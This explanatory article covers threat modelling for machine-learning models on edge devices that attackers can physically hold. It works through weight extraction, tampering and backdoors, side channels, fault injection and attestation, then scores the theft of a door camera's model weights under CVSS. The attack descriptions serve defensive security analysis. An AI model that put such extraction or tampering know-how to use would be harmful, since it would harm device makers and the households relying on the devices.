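# Threat modelling for AI models on edge devices that attackers can physically handle

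## Models on devices that attackers can hold

An edge device runs a trained machine-learning model near the source of its data, outside a guarded data centre. July 2026 guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists examples including smartphones with on-device assistants, industrial controllers, autonomous vehicles and drones, smart sensors, and medical diagnostic devices. Developers usually train the model centrally and ship a finished copy. A local model avoids the delay of a round trip to a server, works without a connection, and lets the raw data stay where it was generated.

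Running a model on an edge device also puts it in hardware that somebody else holds. That person may copy the storage, attach instruments to the circuit board or replace the software. Engineers use threat modelling to work out in advance what such a person could do. The resulting threat model is a structured statement of what needs protection, from whom, against which actions, and under which assumptions. For example, a banking app might compare the user's face with a stored picture before it releases a payment. Its threat model might assume that the attacker owns the phone and controls its operating system, and that the phone's manufacturer is honest. It might also require that the face-matching model stay secret and unaltered. If the manufacturer might be dishonest, the engineers have to redo most of the analysis.

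An asset is anything worth protecting. In the banking app, the assets are the model's weights, the user's face images, any decryption key and the correctness of the match. An adverse action is what an attacker does to an asset, which can be to read, alter, replace, observe, disturb or block it. Analysts divide the device into components they can examine separately, such as flash storage, working memory or the update channel, and ask which adverse actions each one allows.

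An attack can damage one or more of a model's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is secrecy, which is lost when a rival copies the weights. Integrity is correctness, which is lost when someone edits the weights so that a face recognition model accepts a stranger. Availability is usability when needed, and an attack can reduce it without changing the model's answers. For example, accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips built to run neural networks quickly, save energy by skipping zeros. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves a phone's accelerator fewer zeros to skip. The attack increased battery consumption by 14 to 21% while the model stayed accurate.

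Proximity is how close an attacker must get to the device. An attacker who sends a crafted text message to a phone's spam filter is remote, one who holds a printed pattern up to a camera is nearby, and one who has the opened device on a workbench is as close as possible. Proximity also affects severity ratings such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10.

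### From the developer to the output

A model reaches the device as data. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a structured survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists what a phone's model file contains: the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), the weights (the numbers set by training), the required form of inputs and outputs, and helpers such as labels or a vocabulary. On a very small device, the developer builds all this into the firmware, the device's basic software, as Vakulenko (2020) explains in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, written for the chip designer Arm. A larger device keeps the model in a separate file. In both cases, the data is in flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

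Developers often shrink a model by quantisation, which replaces each weight *w* with a small integer *q* and a scale *s* that many weights share, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.002, the stored integer 37 stands for a weight of 0.074. The scales are a less obvious asset, because a thief who copies the integers without them learns the proportions among weights that share a scale, but not their true size. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a defence that keeps only the scales in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area isolated from the rest of the device's software. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, is one such area.

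If the developer encrypts the file, the key becomes an asset too, and it can leak before anyone has bought the device. Vakulenko points out that strictly controlling secret keys is difficult and expensive in a factory, where workers program the flash storage.

Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* describes how an app loads an encrypted model. The app hands the encrypted package to a system service, which checks the app's name, version and developer key against a policy. A small program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) derives the decryption key and returns it to the service. The service then decrypts the model and passes it to the accelerator. When the app has finished, the service clears its own memory, but model data can survive for some time in unallocated memory on a graphics processor. By then, the model has existed in readable form in at least two components, the service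 and the accelerator.

While a model runs, the device's memory holds the weights, the user's input and the intermediate results. The input may be sensitive because phone apps can automatically insert personal data into a language model's prompt, according to *TZ-LLM* (2025). An attacker who takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, can steal both the weights and the user data while the model is running (*FlexServe*, 2026).

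An attacker can also tamper with the model's output before other software acts on it. In the banking app, an attacker could change the answer from "no match" to "match" before it reaches the payment code, without altering the model. *TinyMLOps* (2022) raises this case, and notes that even a mathematical proof that the unmodified model produced the answer would not rule out a forged input.

### Why an encrypted file does not settle the matter

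Encrypting the stored model file, known as encryption at rest, protects it from anyone without the key while the device is switched off. But the device normally has to decrypt the model to run it, because its processor or accelerator computes with the unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption avoids this step by computing on encrypted data, but it requires far more computation.

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602, or 41%, shipped their models without encryption. The researchers ran the apps that had encrypted models, searched their memory for decrypted copies, and recovered models from 66% of them. They deliberately used simple tools, so the figures are closer to a lower bound than to the limit of what a skilled attacker could get.

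Those numbers are six years old, and developers have had encryption options for some time. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes one that encrypts the model when the developer compiles the app. But plaintext models are still common. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's own operating systems and found readable weights or other learned parameters in 368. Part of that count relies on a slightly lenient sampling test, which 43 of the 281 raw weight files passed only on samples in which every value was the same.

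Some developers keep the model out of storage by having the app download it into memory for each use. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains that an attacker with full control of the phone can still capture the model as the app passes it to the software that runs it.

In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe an imagined contest between an attacker and the developer of a health app. The attacker downloads the app, finds that its model is encrypted, and looks for the model in the phone's memory instead. The developer moves the model into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker then tries side channels, such as power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing, which unintentionally reveal what a chip computes. The developer randomises the traffic that leaks. Finally, the attacker queries the model and trains a copy on its answers, so the developer makes the answers slightly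 misleading.

Some of these attacks and defences are less practical than others. When Nayan and colleagues tried published ones on real models, they could not reproduce many of them, and others performed worse than reported. For side channels, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports no known attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

### The same model in the cloud

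Outsiders can normally only send queries to a cloud model and receive its answers. They can still use these inputs and outputs to train a copy that behaves like the model, which is called functional extraction. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang and Li, 2023) studies it as a major threat to commercial machine-learning platforms. The copy's weights differ from the original's, but this may not matter to the attacker.

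Direct extraction means obtaining a model's actual weights or architecture. In the cloud, an attacker must first break into the server and then get the data out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes the attacker has already broken in and reached the unencrypted weights. Without physical access to copy the weights onto a USB drive, the attacker still has to send an enormous amount of data out over the network.

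An attacker who holds an edge device also holds a copy of the model's weights. *TinyMLOps* points out that functional extraction becomes easier too, because the attacker can query the local copy thousands of times without sending a network request. A cloud operator might notice the unusual volume and cut off the account, but nobody monitors the queries someone runs on their own phone.

Having the real weights also helps with later attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report on a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real phone apps into a form that can be analysed mathematically. Attacks that used the converted model to compute deceptive inputs succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without access to the model's internals.

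Running a model on an edge device has one clear confidentiality advantage, since the user's photographs or speech need not be sent to the operator's server. However, it also exposes the operator's model to the user.

### Who holds the device

The attacker in Sun and colleagues' study is a person who installs an app on her own phone. Other attackers who hold a device differ: some have less time, others have far better laboratories, and many have no interest in the model itself.

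| Holder | Time with the device | Tools and access | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Unlimited | The passcode; free software that removes the maker's restrictions ("jailbreaking") | Avoid a fee, defeat a check, satisfy curiosity |
| Thief | Uncertain, and the owner may erase the device remotely | Usually a locked device and modest equipment | Resale, or the victim's data |
| Competitor | As long as it likes, on as many units as it buys | A laboratory and specialists; can afford to destroy samples | Copy the model and save the cost of developing it |
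| Repairer | Hours or days | An open case, service equipment, sometimes the passcode | Copy data, or return the device altered |
| Hostile operator | The device's working life | Administrator rights and physical control | Make a working device report or permit what suits the operator |
| Military captor | Long, though the findings go out of date | A state laboratory; perhaps a damaged device | Learn how the system recognises things, and deceive those still in use |

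A repairer has to return a working device, so they can't use some of the methods available to a competitor. The debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development, is important to both. Vakulenko warns that if the maker leaves it open, it gives full access to memory at any moment of operation.

The competitor and the captor rarely care about the particular device they hold. Sun and colleagues estimate that a stolen model can save a rival up to millions of dollars in licence fees and research. Makers also install the same model on many devices, so what an attacker learns from one applies to the rest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested existing defences against deceptive inputs on a small network. The defences gave some protection when the attacker had no access to the model's internals. Once the attacker could study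 an identical copy on another device, all of them failed except retraining the model with different settings, which is expensive to do for every customer. This weakens the argument that physical attacks reach only one device at a time. Opening devices does not scale, but an attacker may be able to use the key or model found in one device against many others.

### Altered models and proof of what is running

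Tampering means changing a model, its inputs or its execution to make the device behave as the attacker wants. One form is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a car's sign recogniser might work correctly except when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it.

Agyemang and colleagues altered only 16 bytes in one weight file of an Apple model that predicts a user's interactions, and 7 of their 8 test inputs then produced a different answer. They did this on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. A normal iPhone keeps its system files on a sealed volume and checks the seal when it starts, so an attacker would first need control over the start-up process. The researchers saw no further check when the phone loaded or ran the model.

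This kind of start-up check is called secure boot. The device holds a public key that nobody can change, and uses it to verify the developer's signature on each piece of software before running it. If the model is part of the signed firmware, the same check covers it. Vakulenko adds that a model needs a separate verification key if a different company supplies it and updates it on its own schedule.

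An attacker with physical access to a device can target the signature check that verifies its software at startup. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage change or an electromagnetic pulse, to cause an error they can use. If the error occurs when the device compares signatures, it may start altered software as though it were genuine.

Attestation gives outside parties cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software a device is running, which secure boot alone does not. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes using attestation to check a device before it joins a network. It can also control access to the model. In the scheme described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer distributes the model encrypted, and a separate authority releases the key only to software whose evidence matches an agreed policy. Microsoft's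 *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that an approved system can still load a poisoned model, so the evidence has to cover the model as well as the software around it. Attestation also identifies the machine rather than the person holding it, so a captured drone with its original software intact would pass unless its operators had already revoked its access.

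## A threat table by component and adverse action, worked through for a door camera

Which attacks matter depends on the product. Engineers can work this out with a threat table, which has a row for each thing an attacker could do to each component of a device. The row also records how close the attacker has to come and which properties the attack damages. Making the table takes eight steps:

1. Draw the device, including every chip, port and connection that the model, its inputs or its outputs pass through.
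2. List the components and the assets in each one.
3. Go through the adverse actions (read, alter, replace, observe, disturb, block) for each component, and write down the ones that would harm an asset.
4. State the proximity that each action requires.
5. Mark whether the action damages confidentiality, integrity or availability.
6. Rank the rows.
7. Choose defences, starting with the highest-ranked rows.
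8. Record the assumptions behind the ranking and the defences.

The third step takes the most work, because a device with eight components and six kinds of adverse action has 48 combinations to consider. Most need only a line explaining why they don't matter, but going through them all turns up attacks that engineers would miss if they listed only the ones they had read about.

A component left off the system diagram gets no rows in the threat table, and AI components are easy to leave off. Microsoft (2026) notes that an edge deployment may include prompts, policies and retrieval data (documents that the model looks things up in), none of which would appear on a circuit diagram.

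### Where the parts of the method come from

No published standard appears to set out exactly this procedure, but most of its parts come from two standards. The idea of a row comes from the Common Criteria (2022), a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, which defines a threat as an adverse action performed by a threat agent on an asset. In one of its examples, a paid hacker (the agent) remotely copies (the adverse action) confidential files (the asset) from a company network.

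The Common Criteria add that an adverse action affects the properties that give an asset its value, commonly its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They place the process of finding threats outside their scope, but warn that the usefulness of an evaluation depends heavily on how well that process is done. Going through every component and action is one way to find the threats.

Other published methods organise the search for threats differently. Arm's *PSA* (2018) announced the release of example analyses for a water meter, a web camera and an asset tracker. Arm's *Five steps to successful threat modelling* begins with how people use the device, who interacts with it and which assets need protection. *An IoT Analysis Framework* is closer to the component table. It divides a smart camera system into five major components, designs test cases to cover them, and reports a range of vulnerabilities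 in five cameras on the market. However, it tests finished products, whereas a threat table is most useful before the design is final.

*Threat Model Thursday*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, examines Arm's camera analysis using four questions: what the engineers are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. The eight steps cover only the first three. To answer the fourth, the engineers need to compare the finished table with attacks that people have carried out.

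The proximity column comes from CVSS. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, defines four values for the attack vector. "Network" covers attacks from anywhere on the internet, and "Adjacent" covers those from the same local network or over a short-range radio link. "Local" means the attacker works through the device's own software, for example at its keyboard, or tricks a user into opening a malicious file. "Physical" means the attacker has to touch or manipulate the device.

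For an edge device, "Physical" is too broad. It covers both a visitor who presses a reset button and a laboratory that spends a month on one chip. A finer scale has six levels:

| Proximity | What it means for a door camera | Nearest CVSS value |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Anywhere on the internet | Network |
| Same network | Connected to the household's Wi-Fi | Adjacent |
| Nearby without contact | On the doorstep, touching nothing | No good match |
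| In hand | Holding the closed camera | Physical |
| Opened | Able to reach the circuit board | Physical |
| Chip level | Measuring or disturbing a single chip with laboratory equipment | Physical |

Someone who holds a photograph up to the lens doesn't use the network or touch the camera, so none of the CVSS values describes them well. "Local" has no level of its own in the finer scale because it describes access to software rather than distance, so someone who takes over the camera's operating system from another country is still remote.

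### The door camera

The example is an imaginary camera mounted beside a front door. An image sensor sends pictures to a processor with a built-in accelerator. A face recognition model converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software compares it with the residents' stored templates. If one matches, the camera sends a signal along a wire to open the lock.

The camera stores its model encrypted in flash storage, and a key store inside the processor holds the decryption key. The camera decrypts the model into working memory when it starts, and downloads updates from the maker's server. Every camera of this type has the same model, but each household has its own face templates.

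The table lists the camera's main threats before the engineers have added any further defences.

| Component | Adverse action | Proximity | Property lost | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | Alter the input by showing the camera a picture of a resident | Nearby without contact | Integrity | One household |
| Stored model | Read the encrypted model file | Opened | Confidentiality, if the attacker also gets the key | The maker, for every camera |
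| Stored model | Replace the model with one that accepts a stranger | Opened | Integrity | One household |
| Working memory | Read the decrypted weights and the face templates | Opened | Confidentiality | The maker, for every camera; one household for the templates |
| Accelerator | Observe power use or radio emissions to work out the weights | Chip level | Confidentiality | The maker, for every camera |
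| Accelerator | Disturb a calculation so that a stranger matches | Chip level | Integrity | One household |
| Debug port | Read or alter memory while the camera runs | Opened | Confidentiality and integrity | The maker, for every camera; one household |
| Key store | Read the decryption key | Chip level | Confidentiality | The maker, for every camera |
| Update channel | Replace an update with an altered model | Remote | Integrity and availability | Every household |
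| Update channel | Block updates so that a known flaw remains | Same network | Availability | One household |
| Door-lock output | Replace the camera's signal with a false "open" | In hand | Integrity | One household |

The proximity column describes the simplest form of each attack. A software flaw might also let a remote attacker read the working memory, and the engineers would give that attack its own row because it needs different defences.

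The table omits some combinations because they matter little. For example, anyone can block the sensor by taping over the lens, but the residents can still use their keys. If the camera were the only way to open the door, the table would need a row for this attack.

Each row describes a single action, although an attacker may need several. For example, a thief needs both the encrypted model file and the key to get anything useful. Engineers who read the rows separately might conclude that neither copying the file nor reading the key does much harm.

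### Ranking, defences and assumptions

The household and the maker would rank these threats differently. The Common Criteria define an asset as something that the product's owner presumably values. The household owns the camera and values its privacy and a secure front door, but has little reason to care whether the maker's model weights stay secret. The table therefore needs to record who would bear the loss in each row.

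For the household, the false "open" signal is probably the most important threat. A burglar who pulls the camera off the wall may be able to reach the wire behind it, and doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. The best defence is to move the decision to unlock indoors, to a lock controller that only accepts cryptographically authenticated messages. The burglar would then have to make the camera itself produce a valid message, by opening it or fooling it.

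The altered update is the maker's first priority because it works remotely and reaches every camera. Makers usually defend against it by signing each update and having the camera check the signature. The ways of taking the weights come next. Of these, the debug port is the cheapest to fix, since the maker can disable it before the camera leaves the factory.

Giving each camera its own decryption key protects the face templates, because a key from one camera won't unlock another household's data. But every camera decrypts the same model, so a thief who gets the key from any one of them can obtain the weights they all use.

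The Common Criteria divide defences between the product and its surroundings. Evaluators check only the product's defences and assume that the surroundings are as described. For the camera, checking the signature on an update is the product's job, but guarding the server that signs updates falls to the surroundings. If the maker guards that server badly, the camera could pass its evaluation and still install an attacker's update.

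This is why the last step of the procedure matters. The Common Criteria allow assumptions about a product's surroundings, but not about the product's own behavior. The camera's engineers may therefore assume that a burglar can't reach the indoor lock controller, but they have to test whether the debug port is closed.

Assumptions can also remove an attacker from the analysis. PSA Certified's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022), for example, requires that the camera's administrator not be hostile. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect the household, but when the aim is to protect the maker's weights, the assumption leaves out a customer who buys a camera to copy the model.

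### Calculating a score for the theft of the weights

Ranking by judgement works for eleven rows and one team. A company with many products may want comparable scores, and CVSS is an obvious choice. CVSS was designed for known flaws, so scoring a row means assuming that the flaw exists.

The CVSS 3.1 base score adds two quantities, impact and exploitability. Impact depends on how much confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) the attack destroys:

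Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

Each loss counts as 0.56 if it is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. Exploitability depends on the attack vector (*AV*), the complexity of the attack (*AC*), the privileges the attacker needs beforehand (*PR*), and whether another person has to do something (*UI*):

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, or zero if the impact is zero. This formula applies when the scope is "unchanged", meaning the damage stays within the part of the system that one security authority controls, such as the camera's own operating system. A different version applies when the damage spreads further.

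Suppose an attacker can copy the camera's decrypted weights easily, without an account or anyone's help. The attack damages only confidentiality, and the loss is high, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.

In one version of the theft, a software flaw lets anyone on the internet download the weights. The constants are 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction:

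Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**

In the other version, the attacker has to connect to a debug port that allows reading but not writing. The attack vector is now physical, with a constant of 0.2, and everything else stays the same:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.915

Base score = 3.595 + 0.915 = 4.510, which rounds up to **4.6**

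The constants come from FIRST's specification, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) also scores a flaw that makes a web server reveal the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The ratings are the same as for the network theft, so the score is again 7.5.

On FIRST's scale, 7.5 is "High" and 4.6 is "Medium". The attacker ends up with the same weights in both cases.

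### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the formula with a lookup table. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare representative combinations from the groups. It used their answers to rank the groups and assign scores. A calculator looks up a combination's group and adjusts the group's score according to where the combination falls within it.

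Version 4.0 also drops the scope rating. Analysts instead separately rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to any other systems. This suits the door camera, because a false "open" signal harms the lock and the house more than the camera. If an attack on a device could predictably injure someone, the organisation using the device can record that, and this affects the score.

A new rating called "Attack Requirements" covers conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, such as having to act at exactly the right moment. An optional rating called "Automatable" records whether an attacker can automate the whole attack across many targets, but it doesn't affect the score.

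Version 4.0 keeps the four attack vectors and the lower severity for physical attacks. It combines the attack vector, required privileges and user interaction into one of three levels, and every physical attack falls into the least severe level.

The size of the reduction can differ between versions 3.1 and 4.0. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device. The flaw scores 9.3 if the attacker can reach the device from the internet and 8.6 if the attacker needs local access, a difference of 0.7. With the corresponding ratings, the version 3.1 formula gives 9.8 and 8.4, a difference of 1.4. The guide doesn't give a score for an attacker who needs physical access.

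### Why physical access lowers the score

FIRST explains that more people can attack a device across a network than can touch it, so a flaw open to network attack should get a higher score. This makes sense for a server in a locked room, which almost no one can touch.

It makes much less sense for the door camera, because anyone who wants to handle one can buy it. Using the physical score counts the difficulty of getting access, even though the threat model starts by assuming the attacker already has the camera.

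The reduction is large enough to affect priorities. Suppose a physical attack is easy to carry out, needs no privileges or help from anyone else, and completely destroys confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the scope is unchanged, the version 3.1 formula gives it 6.8. A company that fixes only flaws rated "High" or above (7.0 or more) would never fix a flaw that requires physical access and leaves the scope unchanged, no matter how much damage it allowed.

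The formula also makes little distinction among physical attacks, with no separate values for holding the camera, opening it and working on one of its chips. An analyst can rate the laboratory attack as highly complex, but this only lowers the score for stealing the weights from 4.6 to 4.2. That greatly understates the practical difference for the maker, because far more customers could plug in a cable than could take measurements from a chip.

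The CVSS maintainers set the constant for physical access by fitting the formula to their own judgements of severity, not by estimating how many people can reach a device. They assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until it reproduced those groups, accepting errors of up to half a point. There is no particular reason to expect constants based on judgements about vulnerabilities in general to fit a product that the attacker can buy in a shop.

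One good argument for the lower score is that physical attacks take time, and an attacker can't carry out a thousand of them at once. An attacker who exploits a flaw over the internet may be able to. Whether this limit on physical attacks protects the camera depends on what the attacker wants from it.

### Loss per device and loss per model

Suppose the maker has sold 100,000 cameras, and a specialist needs one day to open one and read its memory. An attacker who wants the face templates of 1,000 households has to get hold of each household's camera and put in about 1,000 days of specialist work, so the need for physical access limits the damage in this case.

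An attacker who wants the weights needs one camera and one day. All 100,000 cameras hold the same weights, so opening a second would gain the attacker nothing. The attacker can buy the camera from a shop instead of taking one from somebody's house.

If each household's templates are worth *h* and the model is worth *M*, an attacker who opens *k* cameras causes a loss of *k* × *h* + *M*. The template loss grows with every camera opened, while the model loss stays at *M* after the first.

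CVSS gives both thefts a base score of 4.6, because reading one household's templates and reading the weights are both physical attacks with a high loss of confidentiality. FIRST says that the number of customers on a product line is outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 has an optional rating, value density, for how much an attacker gains from a single attack, but it doesn't change the score. It's also unclear which of its two values applies here. One camera has few resources of its own, which suggests the lower value, but it contains a model that the maker uses in its whole product line.

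Theft of the weights can also harm people other than the maker. Attackers may be able to use a stolen model to learn about the people whose photographs trained it, even if those people never owned a door camera. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two such attacks. Model inversion reconstructs training examples from a model's outputs, and membership inference tests whether particular data was in the training set.

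Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stolen copy of the model can also help with attacks on other households. An attacker could open a purchased camera, copy its model, and use the copy to find a printed pattern that the model mistakes for a resident. They could then try the pattern on other people's doorsteps without touching the cameras there.

The maker can't undo the loss. Sending out a new model might make the printed pattern useless, but a competitor with the old weights can keep using them. This is why the table has a column for who is affected. A theft that exposes the maker's model should rank above one that needs the same proximity but affects a single household, unless the model isn't worth much.

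### Regrading the camera when the attacker already has it

Defenders of CVSS can reply to these criticisms that the base score was meant to measure how severe a flaw is, not the risk it poses. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation stands to lose, which CVSS leaves to the analyst. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. FIRST likewise warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk, and recommends adding information about where the product is used.

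This reply is fair, so a 4.6 doesn't show that the theft is unimportant. But somebody has to add the missing information, and FIRST expects the organisation that uses the product to do it, because a supplier may not know where its customers will install it. The door camera's user is a household that has probably never heard of CVSS and has no stake in keeping the weights secret. The customer might even be the thief. The maker knows where its cameras will go and what its model is worth, so it should do the regrading itself.

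One of two helpful adjustments in CVSS 3.1 is the modified attack vector, which replaces the original attack vector with one that fits the circumstances. Analysts mostly use it to lower a score, for example when a firewall protects the vulnerable device. But FIRST also allows adjustments that raise the score if the real situation is worse than the supplier assumed.

The second adjustment is the confidentiality requirement, which reflects how much a leak would harm the organisation. It multiplies the confidentiality loss by 0.5 if the requirement is low, 1 if medium and 1.5 if high. "High" is for losses likely to be catastrophic for the organisation or the people associated with it.

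If the threat model assumes that the attacker has the camera, the maker can set the modified attack vector to "Network". This doesn't mean that the attack happens over a network. It removes the reduction for physical access, on the grounds that anyone who wants a camera can get one. The score rises from 4.6 to 7.5, and to 9.3 if the maker also sets the confidentiality requirement to high:

Modified impact = 6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) = 5.393

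Regraded score = 5.393 + 3.887 = 9.280, which rounds up to **9.3**

A more cautious analyst might choose "Local", because someone with an opened camera is in a similar position to someone sitting at a computer. The table shows the scores for weight theft under each combination of the two adjustments.

| Attack vector used | Low confidentiality requirement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
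| Local | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Adjacent | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Network | 5.7 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The same theft can score anywhere from 2.8 to 9.3, so the maker needs to explain its choices. FIRST doesn't say which adjustment to use in which circumstance, but its guide suggests documenting adjustments and perhaps having management approve them.

The model's value affects the score about as much as the attack vector does. If the maker downloaded a free face recognition model and barely changed it, the confidentiality requirement is low, and the theft scores 5.7 even without the reduction for physical access. If the model took years to develop and is the main reason people buy the camera, a high requirement is easier to justify.

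FIRST's *User Guide* says an organisation may lower the confidentiality requirement by one step if the device encrypts the information in storage, which would bring the valuable model's score down from 9.3 to 7.5. But the camera has to decrypt the model to run it, and the attacker in this case reads it from working memory. The maker shouldn't take the reduction unless it has also protected the model in working memory.

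An unset confidentiality requirement counts as high in version 4.0 but medium in version 3.1. A maker using 4.0 can therefore lower the score for a model of little value but can't raise it for a valuable one.

Neither adjustment in version 3.1 accounts for how many cameras are affected. The maker could argue that a high confidentiality requirement already covers exposure of the whole product line, since it reflects the total harm to the company. That argument works for the weights, but less well for face templates, where the harm depends on how many cameras the attacker opens. The maker should keep the column for who is affected next to the score, and write "possession assumed; same model in every camera" beside the weights.

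## What published threat catalogues for embedded devices list and leave out

The door camera's threat table came from analysing a single product. Engineers can check a table like this against published catalogues of threats to embedded devices, which are machines with a small computer built in. Four published analyses are useful for a device that runs a trained model, but they divide the problem differently, and only two list the model as something to protect.

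*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on machine learning that runs on microcontrollers, small chips with memory measured in kilobytes. It describes eleven attacks: four on the hardware, three on communications and updates, and four on the model.

In the PSA Certified scheme, laboratories test the root of trust in a connected device's chip, which is the small core of hardware and software that the rest of the device relies on. PSA Certified (2024) gives the laboratories example attacks, grouped by the security function each one threatens.

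*The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a catalogue that starts from a device's properties, such as having a debug port. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains the catalogue.

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who all work at Intel, start from the assets of an AI system and ask what an attacker could do to each.

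| Analysis | Unit of analysis | Physical access | Is the model an asset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huckelberry and colleagues | An attack | Assumed, along with tools for complex attacks | Yes |
| PSA Certified | A security function of the root of trust | Level 2 counts it for developing an attack; Levels 3 and 4 also count it for repeating one | No |
| EMB3D | A property of the device | Assumed for sample devices; some threats also require it on the target | Not by name |
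| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | A capability over an asset | One of many ways to gain a capability, with no grade of its own | Yes |

### Scores for attacks on a device in the attacker's hands

Huckelberry and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the device physically or remotely, can send any packets on its network, and has the tools for complex physical attacks. They leave out attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which many microcontrollers lack. They give every attack a CVSS score, and these four cover the range:

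| Attack | Attack vector | Complexity | Loss of confidentiality / integrity / availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Physical | High | High / none / none | 4.2 |
| Memory extraction | Physical | Low | High / none / none | 4.6 |
| Memory flashing | Physical | Low | None / high / high | 6.1 |
| Model update | Adjacent | High | High / high / high | 7.5 |

None of the four needs privileges or help from a user, and all leave the scope unchanged.

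Memory extraction is the same attack as the theft through the door camera's debug port, and it has the same ratings and score. In memory flashing, the attacker writes through such a port and can replace the model and the software around it. An attacker who sends the device a false update over the local network can do much the same damage, and that attack scores 7.5. All eight attacks that the survey classes as physical are rated "Medium".

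Five of those eight have the same score of 4.2: side channels, deceptive inputs, functional extraction, backdoors, and model inversion. But these attacks differ in how close the attacker must be to the device. The survey describes attackers who plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, which they can do without touching a device. Someone who puts a misleading pattern on a road sign has to be near the road but doesn't have to handle the car's camera. Huckelberry and colleagues say they assume physical access in most cases, which is a reasonable simplification for a survey. However, an engineer who copied the ratings into a threat table would misstate how close some attackers need to be.

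The survey is more useful on defences, because it covers whether each one would fit on the chip. In one example, a model that recognises spoken keywords takes up 687 KB of a chip's 1 MB of flash storage, leaving 312 KB for everything else. A common software library for encrypted network connections needs 45 to 300 KB, plus the networking code underneath it. Masking, which randomises a chip's intermediate values so that its power use reveals less, can take more than seven times the computation and eleven times the memory in the worst case. Secure boot is widely available on cheap chips and adds little overhead. So engineers can't assume that the standard defence against each threat will be practical on a small device.

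PSA Certified scores the attacker's effort instead of the damage. Evaluators give points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and inside knowledge it requires, the number of sample devices, and the equipment. They score each attack once for identification, which is the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds, and once for exploitation, which is the work of repeating it on another device. They then add the two scores, and a higher total means a harder attack. To pass, a chip has to resist every attack rated up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4.

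| Example attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a flash chip to find a key, then use the key remotely | 9 | 4 | 13 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Fault injection that exposes a secret shared by all devices | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Fault injection repeated on every target | 11 | 9 | 20 | 3, 4 |
| Probe the memory chips beside the processor | 11 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
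| Grind open the chip and probe its internal flash | 16 | 14 | 30 | None |

The two fault injection attacks are equally hard to develop, but their scores differ by seven points because the first exposes what PSA Certified calls a class secret, which is the same in every device of that type. The attacker does the physical work once and can then attack the other devices with software. At Level 2, a physical attack is in scope only if it works this way, since the scheme excludes physical work in the exploitation phase. PSA Certified notes that if the grinding attack exposed a class secret, Levels 3 and 4 would include it, because only the 16 points for identification would remain.

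CVSS lacked this distinction for the door camera, whose weights fit the definition of a class secret. Evaluators don't rate the theft of weights, because the certification scheme protects something else. If they rated it as the theft of a class secret, the 10 points for repeating the memory-probing attack would disappear, leaving 11, and a device certified at Level 2 would have to resist the attack.

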